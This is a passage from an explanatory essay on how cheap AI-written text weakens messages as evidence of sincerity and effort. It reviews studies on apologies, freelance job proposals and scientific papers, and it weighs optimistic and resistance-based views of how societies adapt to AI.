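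Suppose Tom jokes about Ana's divorce at a dinner party. To apologise well, he has to work out why the joke hurt, which shows that he now understands what he did wrong and that he values the friendship enough to make the effort. Ana needs evidence of both, so she would not be satisfied by a heartfelt apology for interrupting the dinner, which misunderstands what he did, or by an accurate one that seemed to take no effort, since he may not care. If she suspects that a chatbot wrote the apology, she can doubt both his understanding and his effort.

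In the second example, someone who can talk well about an obscure hobby has probably spent years on it and is unlikely to be the only one. Meeting them is therefore some evidence that a community exists. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think this helps to explain why fringe groups, including conspiracy theorists and extremists, develop elaborate jargon. Learning the jargon takes effort, so using it shows commitment.

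AI makes the jargon almost effortless to imitate. At first, people who see hundreds of posts supporting a conspiracy theory may think it has many more believers than it does. Once they learn how easily anyone can produce such posts, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect them to discount sincere posts as well. This would weaken good movements along with bad ones, because many people will join a strike or a campaign only if enough others will, and they would find it harder to tell how many others would join.

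### When a careful letter gets cheaper

The effect of AI depends on how it changes the effort that sincere and insincere writers need to put into a letter. Suppose a careful letter takes a sincere writer 4 units of effort and an insincere writer 14, because the insincere one has to invent an interest that the sincere one already has. If being believed is worth the same to both, and worth between 4 and 14 units of effort, only the sincere writer will write one, so a reader can tell the two apart.

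| Cost to a sincere writer | Cost to an insincere writer | The letter separates them when being believed is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | between 4 and 14 |
| 2 | 7 | between 2 and 7 |
| 1 | 1 | never |

If AI halves the effort of writing the letter for both sincere and insincere writers, the letter stops being evidence of sincerity on important matters first. When being believed is worth 10, an insincere writer used to lose 4 by writing and now gains 3. But the letter becomes evidence of sincerity on some small matters. When being believed is worth 3, nobody used to write, but now a sincere writer gains 1 by writing, while an insincere one would lose 4.

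Readers can undo this kind of change by asking for a letter that takes twice as much work, which brings the two writers' effort back to 4 and 14. This doesn't work if AI reduces the effort to 1 for both, because ten such letters would take either writer 10. Making writing easier is therefore less of a threat to trust than making it take everyone the same effort.

### When a reader refuses everyone

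A reader who can't tell sincere writers from insincere ones has to trust everyone or no one. Suppose the reader gains 10 by trusting a sincere writer and loses 30 by trusting an insincere one. If a share *s* of writers is sincere, trusting everyone brings an average of 10*s* − 30(1 − *s*), which is positive only if *s* is above 75%. In general, trusting everyone brings a net gain only if the share of sincere writers exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

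If 60% of writers are sincere, a reader who accepts everyone loses an average of 6, so the reader refuses everyone, including the sincere majority. When the letter still worked as evidence and being believed was worth 10, each sincere writer gained 6.

If 80% of writers are sincere, the reader gains an average of 2 by accepting everyone, down from 8 when letters worked as evidence. Sincere writers gain 9 instead of 6 because their letters take less effort. Easier writing can therefore help honest people where most people are honest and mistakes are not too harmful. But it can also attract more dishonest people. If 10 more insincere writers join a group of 80 sincere and 20 insincere ones, the sincere share falls to 73% and the reader refuses everyone.

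### Two earlier warnings

Some writers worried about AI and trust before chatbots were common. The AI researcher Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, describes trust as accepting vulnerability because you expect others not to exploit it. A driver who goes through a green light trusts strangers to stop at the red one. AI systems and people both have to use simplified models of the world to decide what to do, and Kuipers worried that a model might count only the decision-maker's own gain. Under such a model, exploiting anyone who trusts the decision-maker looks like the best choice, because the model leaves out the damage to trust. People then become less willing to cooperate, and society has fewer resources for problems such as climate change.

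Kuipers's argument requires that someone actually exploit trust, while Wojtowicz and DeDeo's requires only that someone might. The two problems would make each other worse. A reader who can use letters to tell honest writers from dishonest ones can cope with many dishonest writers, but once letters stop helping, each additional dishonest writer brings the reader closer to refusing everyone. However, Kuipers's argument rests on reasoning about simple games and doesn't measure what AI has done to trust. It also applies just as well to a greedy company that uses no AI.

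In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called fake people who can pass for real ones online "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He thought the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned to expose the fakes. He worried especially about democracy because whoever controlled the fakes could manipulate voters through their fears or wear them out until they stopped paying attention.

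Dennett wanted governments to ban making or passing on counterfeit people, as they do with counterfeit money. He proposed that AI companies mark their output with something like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and that phones and computers warn users when they detect it. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) called Dennett's essay alarmist. Three years later, Marcus wrote in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* that the need for such a law had grown, citing how cheaply anyone could now fake another person's appearance.

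Such a ban would help people who want to know whether they are talking to a person, but not Ana, who knows that Tom is real and wants to know whether he thought about what he did. Wojtowicz and DeDeo agree that clear labels could preserve mental proofs, but the labels would have to cover messages that real people send with AI's help, and those people often have a reason to remove the labels.

### Apologies and personal messages

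*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies in which people imagined a conflict at work and an apology that followed it. Participants found the apology less genuine, and were less willing to forgive, if the offender had chosen to use AI communication tools. Admitting this didn't help. But using only one of three available tools did no harm, perhaps because the offender still seemed to have done most of the thinking.

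People might react this way simply because they dislike AI users. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with 399 people. In the first, participants read a message from "John" after a neighbourhood event had gone badly. He either apologised or blamed them, and some versions had a label saying that AI had helped. The label made an apology weaker evidence that John was warm and blame weaker evidence that he was cold. In the second study, a label lowered the sender's warmth ratings for thanks and apologies, but not for boasts and blame. This supports Wojtowicz and DeDeo, because dislike of AI users should have lowered the ratings for every kind of message.

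These participants knew when AI had helped, which people usually don't. Zhu and Molnar (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025) showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, and the researchers varied only what they told readers about them. Each score below is the average of ten ratings of Alex, such as how sincere and diligent he seemed. A score of 0 is about the average for all readers.

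| What the researchers told readers | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who were told that he wrote every word. Even readers whom the researchers had reminded about AI judged him as if there were only a 19% chance that AI had written the email (their score lies about a fifth of the way from the first row of the table to the last). Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

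As of November 2024, there was little sign that suspicion of AI was making people distrust ordinary emails. Wojtowicz and DeDeo could reply that readers were still relying on evidence that had already lost much of its value. The experiment can't show whether readers will stop relying on it. Alex was also fictional, so readers lost nothing by misjudging him.

People may also come to see using AI as a kind of effort. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took another person's use of AI as a sign of care for the relationship, and only a few found it insincere. One woman said she almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her. All the participants had used AI for this kind of advice themselves, so they may have been unusually sympathetic.

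Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) were harsher. Many objected to AI in apologies and thank-you messages, and 103 responses complained of laziness or a lack of personal effort. These readers were judging text that AI had partly written, whereas the mother had asked for advice. Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot how to approach her daughter has still made an effort, and the daughter in this case found out. AI doesn't remove the evidence of effort if people still make the effort and others can see it.

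### Job applications

Employers have more reason than Alex's readers to notice when writing takes less effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Its data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The study used a language model to grade how closely proposals fitted the job.

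Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the last months of the data, the same difference in tailoring helped only as much as a price cut of about $15.

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took about a minute and a half, so even a small effort can be informative. Tailoring later stopped predicting five-star work. Among proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, those they spent longer on were less tailored.

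To isolate the effect of losing this signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals. In the model, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Better workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had to rely more on price. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for worse work, and the total value of the market fell by only 1%. The model therefore predicts a less fair market, but not one in which employers refuse everyone.

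In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used about 5 million cover letters, sent over eight months, to study how employers on the same website responded to the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's past record and a reply strengthened by 22%. Employers who had hired before the launch discounted tailored letters more than those who hadn't.

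Tailoring also lost about 36% of its value in letters written without the tool. This looks like the harm to honest people that Wojtowicz and DeDeo predict, where people get less credit for doing their own writing because others might not have done theirs. However, some of the workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed, or what the jobs paid. This doesn't contradict Galdin and Silbert's model, since employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker, such as past ratings, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability, so a worker's record would be a poor replacement for a proposal. But the 19% figure comes from a simulation, and neither study directly shows that better workers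 lost jobs to worse ones after ChatGPT.

### Scientific writing

Reviewers of scientific papers rarely have time to check everything, so they may take polished, complex writing as a rough sign of careful work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted online between 2018 and June 2024. It used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used AI. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

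If AI had only made complex writing easy to produce, we would expect complexity to become uninformative, not a bad sign. The reversal suggests that authors with weaker results relied on AI more, or used it to make weak work sound impressive. The study can't confirm this, because authors chose whether to use AI. The detection method also misses people who edit AI text heavily, and recent papers had little time to reach a journal before the data ended.

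Losing this signal has some benefits. Fluent English was always a poor measure of good science, and judging papers by it favoured native speakers. After researchers started using AI, they posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the website. The increase reached 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably found writing in English hardest. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on the writing may look at the author's reputation and university instead. This could take away much of what these researchers gained.

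### Other kinds of proof

People who stop trusting letters can ask for a live meeting instead. This restores much of the evidence that letters used to provide, because the questioner can ask things that nobody could prepare for and the other person has little time to consult AI. Meeting in person works best, since on a screen someone can read out a chatbot's answers or even appear with a fake face.

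A reference lets the reader rely on a third party who would lose credibility by lying. This works if the reader knows the referee or can easily contact them. Otherwise, AI could have written the reference too.

Proof of identity shows that an account belongs to a particular person, but not that the person is sincere. It can still support trust indirectly, because people who can't start again under a new name risk their reputation if they cheat.

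A wrongdoer can make amends. In three studies by Szanton et al. (2025), making reparation improved people's view of a wrongdoer's response more than apologising did, and sometimes an apology added nothing once the wrongdoer had made reparation. Someone who replaces a window they broke may not need to write a moving apology. Tom has nothing to replace, so he will probably have to talk to Ana.

Some of these substitutes may be better than what they replace. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that signals can be wasteful, as when students spend years on a degree just to show that they can. If AI makes a wasteful signal useless and people find one that takes less effort, everyone may gain. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire more people for short trials, which would show workers' ability more directly than a proposal does.

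### Who can afford them

A substitute for letters helps only if its benefit exceeds the burden of using it. The reader who faces 60% sincere writers, and would gain 10 from each, refuses everyone because letters no longer show who is sincere. A reliable check would let the reader accept only the sincere writers, for an average gain of 6 per person before subtracting the burden. If the burden is 2 per person, the average gain is 4 and the reader can accept the sincere writers. If it is 7, checking brings an average loss of 1, so the reader goes on refusing everyone.

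Live meetings take up the employer's time as well as the applicant's. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Ten-minute calls with all 63 applicants would take more than ten hours, for a job that pays about $108. Employers therefore still need evidence they can read quickly to choose whom to call. Cui and colleagues found that employers gave more weight to a worker's record when deciding whom to contact, but not when making the final offer.

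Losing this evidence is bad for newcomers. They have no record, so a good proposal used to be one of the few ways they could stand out. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants had not yet won a job on the job website they studied.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a poor country whose school has no recognised accreditation. A thoughtful email to a busy professor could once show both ability and motivation, and sometimes led to advice or a place to study. If professors stop trusting such emails, a student at a famous university can still rely on its name, but this student can't. The proofs that replace the email tend to require contacts, documents, travel or a past record, whereas the email required mainly time and thought.

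Some people without connections can gain from AI. The old system also shut out able, sincere people who wrote badly or were writing in a second language. In the letter example, such a person might have faced a cost of 14, and readers would have taken their silence for a lack of interest. AI lets them write a good letter, which helps as long as readers still pay attention to letters.

The studies of Freelancer.com probably understate the harm elsewhere, because the website enforces payment and holds ratings and work histories for returning workers. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have much less to offer in place of a letter. Countries with weak courts and unreliable qualifications would have the same problem on a larger scale, because their people depend more on mental proofs and have fewer substitutes.

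Facts about groups may be the hardest to prove by other means. Someone who wants to know how many others share a grievance can't interview thousands of strangers. A street march is still evidence, because each marcher has to give up an afternoon and a chatbot can't attend. But marches are little use to people who live far apart, or who would be in danger if the authorities saw them there.

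## The view that societies can absorb AI and use it to cooperate better

People who expect societies to cope with AI think people will repair much of the damage by finding new evidence to replace what they lose. Employers, for example, paid more attention to work records when cover letters were no longer very informative. These optimists mainly argue that AI spreads through institutions slowly enough for them to adjust, and that people can use AI to cooperate better than they do now.

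### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They count even transformative technologies as "normal". Electricity changed almost everything, but it took decades and people stayed in control of it.

A better AI model can appear suddenly, but it has little effect on society until someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Similarly, electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had tried replacing their steam engines without changing anything else. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

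Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis to make its predictions, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Failures like this make institutions cautious, and safety laws slow adoption further.

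If they are right, institutions will usually have time to see problems and respond. In 2010, share prices crashed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that reorganising work around AI would take decades and had not really begun, even in software engineering, where AI tools caught on early.

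### How fast AI is spreading

AI apps have a very large number of users, but many of these people may use AI very little. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

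More recent business surveys show a similar gap between use and effects. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share was 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

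Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. The figure was 94.6% two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*.

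AI use is growing quickly, but by early 2026 it had barely changed how many people firms employed, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs. They also expect caution in health care, but AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in the same eleven months, faster than among businesses in general. The survey counts AI use for any purpose, though, so a clinic that drafts letters with AI counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

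AI's effects could also speed up, even if they have been slow so far. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. Narayanan partly agrees, saying in his talk that the comparison with earlier technologies holds unless there is a sudden break, for example because AI starts improving itself. Such a break might also bring AGI, so it matters less for harms that come before AGI.

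More seriously, none of these surveys measures trust, and a firm can keep the same number of employees even if they stop believing one another's emails.

### Harms that don't wait for institutions

The argument that AI will spread slowly is mainly about organisations, but much of the social harm doesn't require any organisation to change. For example, anyone with a chatbot can already use it to write an insincere apology. Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com came to discount tailored letters and rely more on work records within eight months, much faster than factories adapted to electricity. The speed of this change is evidence against slow spread, but the change also supports the broader idea that people adapt, even if this adaptation was worse for newcomers.

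In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can move faster than institutions, because attackers can use AI without waiting for a slow-moving organisation to adopt it. The danger then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover.

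Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded by testing programs automatically, fixing flaws faster and paying people who reported them, and governments didn't have to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that governments have so far done too little to prepare for AI.

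Trust is harder to repair than software. A company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, but people who need a new way to tell whether an apology is sincere have to work one out for themselves and learn that others accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market pressure and regulation have worked fairly well for self-driving cars, where companies with worse safety records have tended to do worse in business. They think neither has worked well for the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. It is fairly easy to tell whether the product failed after a car crash, but researchers still disagree about which social problems the algorithms have caused.

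A loss of trust would resemble the problems of social media more than a car crash, because it would build up slowly, have many causes, and rarely be traceable to one product. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison therefore gives some reason to expect societies to respond late.

They still list the erosion of social trust among several risks that become more important than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI for their own ends and amplify existing problems. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their view therefore counts against the catastrophe claim but is compatible with the harm claim and perhaps even the decline claim.

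This view is also compatible with new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI development, but a legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Someone could agree that AI is a normal technology and still support Dennett's ban on counterfeit people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call existing institutions an important source of stability but say those institutions need serious reform. They predict that societies can absorb AI if they work at it, which is a weaker claim than that societies will absorb it.

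### AI compared with print and markets

Earlier technologies for sharing knowledge may be a better guide to AI's social effects than electricity is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are a new way for people to use what others have learned, rather than minds in the making. They give people access to that knowledge, as print does, and condense it into a form people can act on, as markets and bureaucracies do. The price of wheat, for instance, reflects the harvests of thousands of farms and the needs of millions of buyers, and a baker can use it without knowing about any of them.

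On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Much of the human thought in the letter comes from them, which explains why the letter can be useful even though the employer learns little about the applicant from it.

The comparison with print and markets gives some reason for hope. False and libellous printed material was once a new problem, and people developed editing, peer review and libel law to deal with it. They also added deposit insurance and financial regulators to markets. Yet Farrell and colleagues stress that these protections "did not emerge on their own". People had to work for them over long periods and revise them constantly.

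Condensed information can also hide problems. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key measures of the economy and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. AI models have a similar weakness. Their makers train them to do well on average, so they tend to do worst in rare or new situations. A society that relied heavily on them might serve most people better but people in unusual circumstances worse.

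Absorbing a technology can also be very hard on the people who live through it. Print helped to spread the ideas behind the French Revolution as well as the Enlightenment. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes AI as a new stage of the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies have let millions of strangers work together, but they have also destroyed older, more intimate ways of living, and they often take no account of what happens to particular people. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI, like these earlier inventions, to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones. History therefore suggests that societies can survive such changes, but not that each generation ends up better off.

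### Using AI to solve cooperation problems

The second reason for optimism is that AI might help people cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on this two years before ChatGPT. They were interested in situations where people, or machines, could all gain by working together but can't easily manage it. They identify four things that help:

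- Understanding what others want, believe and can do. Countries preparing for a pandemic have to agree on a fair division of the costs, although the danger and the ability to pay differ between them.
- Communicating, including about things people would rather hide, such as a disease outbreak.
- Making commitments that others can believe. A driver waiting for a parking space might let the cars behind pass if they could promise not to take it.
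- Institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, that make cooperation worthwhile.

AI could contribute to all four, for example by translating, tracking reputations, and improving how groups make decisions. A modest improvement could sometimes make a large difference. In the earlier example, cooperation required people to know a stranger's reputation more than 25% of the time. A tool that raised this from 20% to 30% could make cooperation possible. If fake reviews pushed it back to 20%, the gain would be lost.

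Dafoe and colleagues warn that the abilities that improve cooperation can also do harm. A group that cooperates better can use this to exclude others. Some of these abilities also make coercion easier, since a person who can make a believable promise can probably make a believable threat.

The public goods game shows how cooperation can hurt outsiders. Each token a player contributes gives the group a net gain of 0.6. Suppose the four players are companies, and contributing means keeping prices high as agreed. If each token costs their customers 1, full cooperation earns the companies 48 and costs the customers 80. An AI system that helped the companies trust one another would make society as a whole worse off.

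Better cooperation within groups is therefore good only if it doesn't come at outsiders' expense. Dafoe and colleagues were proposing research, so their paper can't show how well such tools work. Two experiments from 2024 provide better evidence.

### An AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a system to help small groups in Britain find a statement they could agree on. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall predicted ranking. Members then criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

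More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The process also worked with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

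A statement that everyone in a group has seen and accepted could be valuable because it creates common knowledge of what each member would accept. But people can agree to a statement without giving anything up, so the experiment can't show whether these people would have made sacrifices for one another.

An AI mediator may also remove evidence that people have tried to understand each other. If an opponent writes a fair summary of my view, I learn that they took the trouble to understand it, which I can't learn from a summary written by a machine. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe this problem, which could leave a group with a better statement but give its members less reason to trust one another. The group might avoid this if members still had to read and answer each other's criticisms.

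In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), Farrell and Han criticize research on improving democracy with AI for making strong assumptions about how democracy works, often without stating them. One such assumption could be that people disagree mainly because nobody has found the right words. But landlords and tenants, for example, may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about rent because their interests conflict.

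AI may help people find out what kind of disagreement they have. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk and jobs differed mainly in what they predicted and what they thought would cause it. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI and human relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, said that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the benefit people should be measuring.

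More data might eventually settle a disagreement about jobs, but not that one. A mediator who knew this could avoid the wrong kind of argument. Koçak and colleagues didn't test whether showing people such an analysis helps them agree, and they think it may help onlookers more than the opponents.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory with some participants and to discuss something unrelated with the others.

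When the AI argued against a person's theory, their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply held beliefs. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments suggest that the evidence itself persuaded participants. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the AI's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the AI from using facts.

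These results are encouraging for shared belief. Conspiracy theorists often respond to evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing, though many people had thought that evidence could not change their minds. But Costello and colleagues found in 2026 that a chatbot could also talk people into conspiracy theories.

### From experiments to everyday use

A short experiment shows what AI can do when someone designs it for a good purpose and people agree to use it. Both kinds of experiment used paid volunteers, and researchers chose the AI's goal. Companies have other aims, and might prefer a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to because one that argues with its users may lose them.

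The people who most need a tool may be the least likely to use it. Suppose a conversation lowers belief by 20%, but only one in twenty believers has the conversation. Average belief among all believers then falls by 1%. Likewise, a citizens' group that has agreed to use a mediator is easier to help than two groups that refuse to meet.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that GPT-4 Turbo was an ordinary commercial model. The researchers gave it instructions but no special training, so similar assistants can already offer the same facts to anyone who asks. These assistants have over a billion users, so even a small effect per person could add up. This is plausible for people who are curious or unsure, but less so for people who only ask for arguments on their own side.

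Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed, expects personal AI assistants to protect people from manipulation much as spam filters protect them from junk mail. He points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. But spam filters work well partly because hardly anyone wants spam. Someone who enjoys a conspiracy theory or agrees with propaganda may tell their assistant to let it through.

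A better answer is that institutions could provide such tools themselves instead of leaving them to the market. A council could use an AI mediator before a difficult vote, and a school could have students test their beliefs against a chatbot that argues back. This would reach people who would never look for such a tool themselves, but it depends on institutions adopting AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. The two reasons for optimism therefore conflict to some extent. If institutions take decades to reorganise around AI, many of its benefits for cooperation may take decades too, while individuals can already use it to fake apologies.

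## The view that public reaction decides the outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to adjust to AI as it spreads, but people may also fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual catastrophe are implausible largely because they leave out this resistance. He examines Kasirzadeh's imagined collapse and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Both rely on feedback that makes harm worse, and he thinks they omit negative feedback, meaning a reaction that counters a change, such as public resistance to a harmful technology. As a result, he writes, they show "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

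Even weak resistance could make a large difference. In the earlier model of a loop of harms, each cycle adds *g* times as much harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit if *g* is 1 or more. If resistance cancels a share *r* of each addition, the multiplier falls to *g*(1 − *r*), and the total levels off if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. Cancelling a tenth of the added harm is enough when *g* is 1.1, but resistance has to cancel more than half when *g* is 2. Leaving resistance out of the model is therefore a more serious mistake when *g* is only slightly above 1 than when it is much larger.

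Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, although they only deepen the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt but, as Jedlička notes, assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

### How people could redirect AI

Jedlička starts from the idea that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. The standard example is a bank run. A bank that keeps a fifth of its deposits in cash will fail if customers try to withdraw more than that at once, even if the rumour that frightened them was false. Beliefs about AI could come true in a similar way. If students avoid training as translators because they expect AI to take the jobs, agencies that can't find translators will have to use AI. Jedlička adds that when a company lays people off, the political effect depends less on whether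 AI was the cause than on whether the public blames it.

People may then organise. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide societies into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. But he accepts that the direct effects of both revolts were often short-lived. The revolts are good evidence that disruptive technology provokes resistance, but not that resistance works. Jedlička thinks workers may do better this time because many of those at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI.

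Timing matters because early choices can become very hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard track width. Changing it would have been extremely expensive once companies had built thousands of miles of track. An early law on AI could last for the same reason. A late law would be harder to establish because people would already have built so much around AI and tied their savings to it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on optimism about AI.

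Reactions will also differ between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare states to soften job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. This makes a single worldwide decline less likely, since trust could collapse in one country and hold in another. A country that restricts AI may also face rivals that don't.

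Finally, the same product can win some people over and provoke others. Jedlička describes an experiment in which children bonded with a robot within days and turned to it for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may later defend it politically. Others may feel that AI is watching them or telling them what to do, and psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it, a response called reactance. An experiment on children's attachment over a few days is weak evidence about political movements, so this is the most speculative part of his argument.

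### A social break before the technical one

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so far or so fast that it transforms everything else. Jedlička thinks social upheaval could come before that point, though most writers assume it would come with it or after it. He defines a social singularity as a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or delays to new rules are not enough on their own.

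Such a break could happen before AGI exists, because it requires only that people expect AGI, even if they are wrong. Fear of AGI might lead governments to agree on limits, which would help prevent what people feared. It might instead lead to violence between supporters and opponents of AI, or to a war between countries that each believe the other is about to win, and either could seriously damage a society before anyone had built AGI.

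Jedlička says the timing of such a break is nearly impossible to predict, and a simple model of protest shows why. Suppose 100 people are angry about AI. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. Now suppose the second person waits for two others instead of one. Then nobody joins the first, although opinion in the two groups is almost identical.

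This makes his theory hard to test. He accepts that decades of gradual decline could precede a sudden revolt, so a long quiet period would not be evidence against it. He also accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. The theory is more useful as a list of things that other scenarios should include than as a forecast, and Jedlička himself says it is not a complete predictive model.

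### Does a prediction change what people do?

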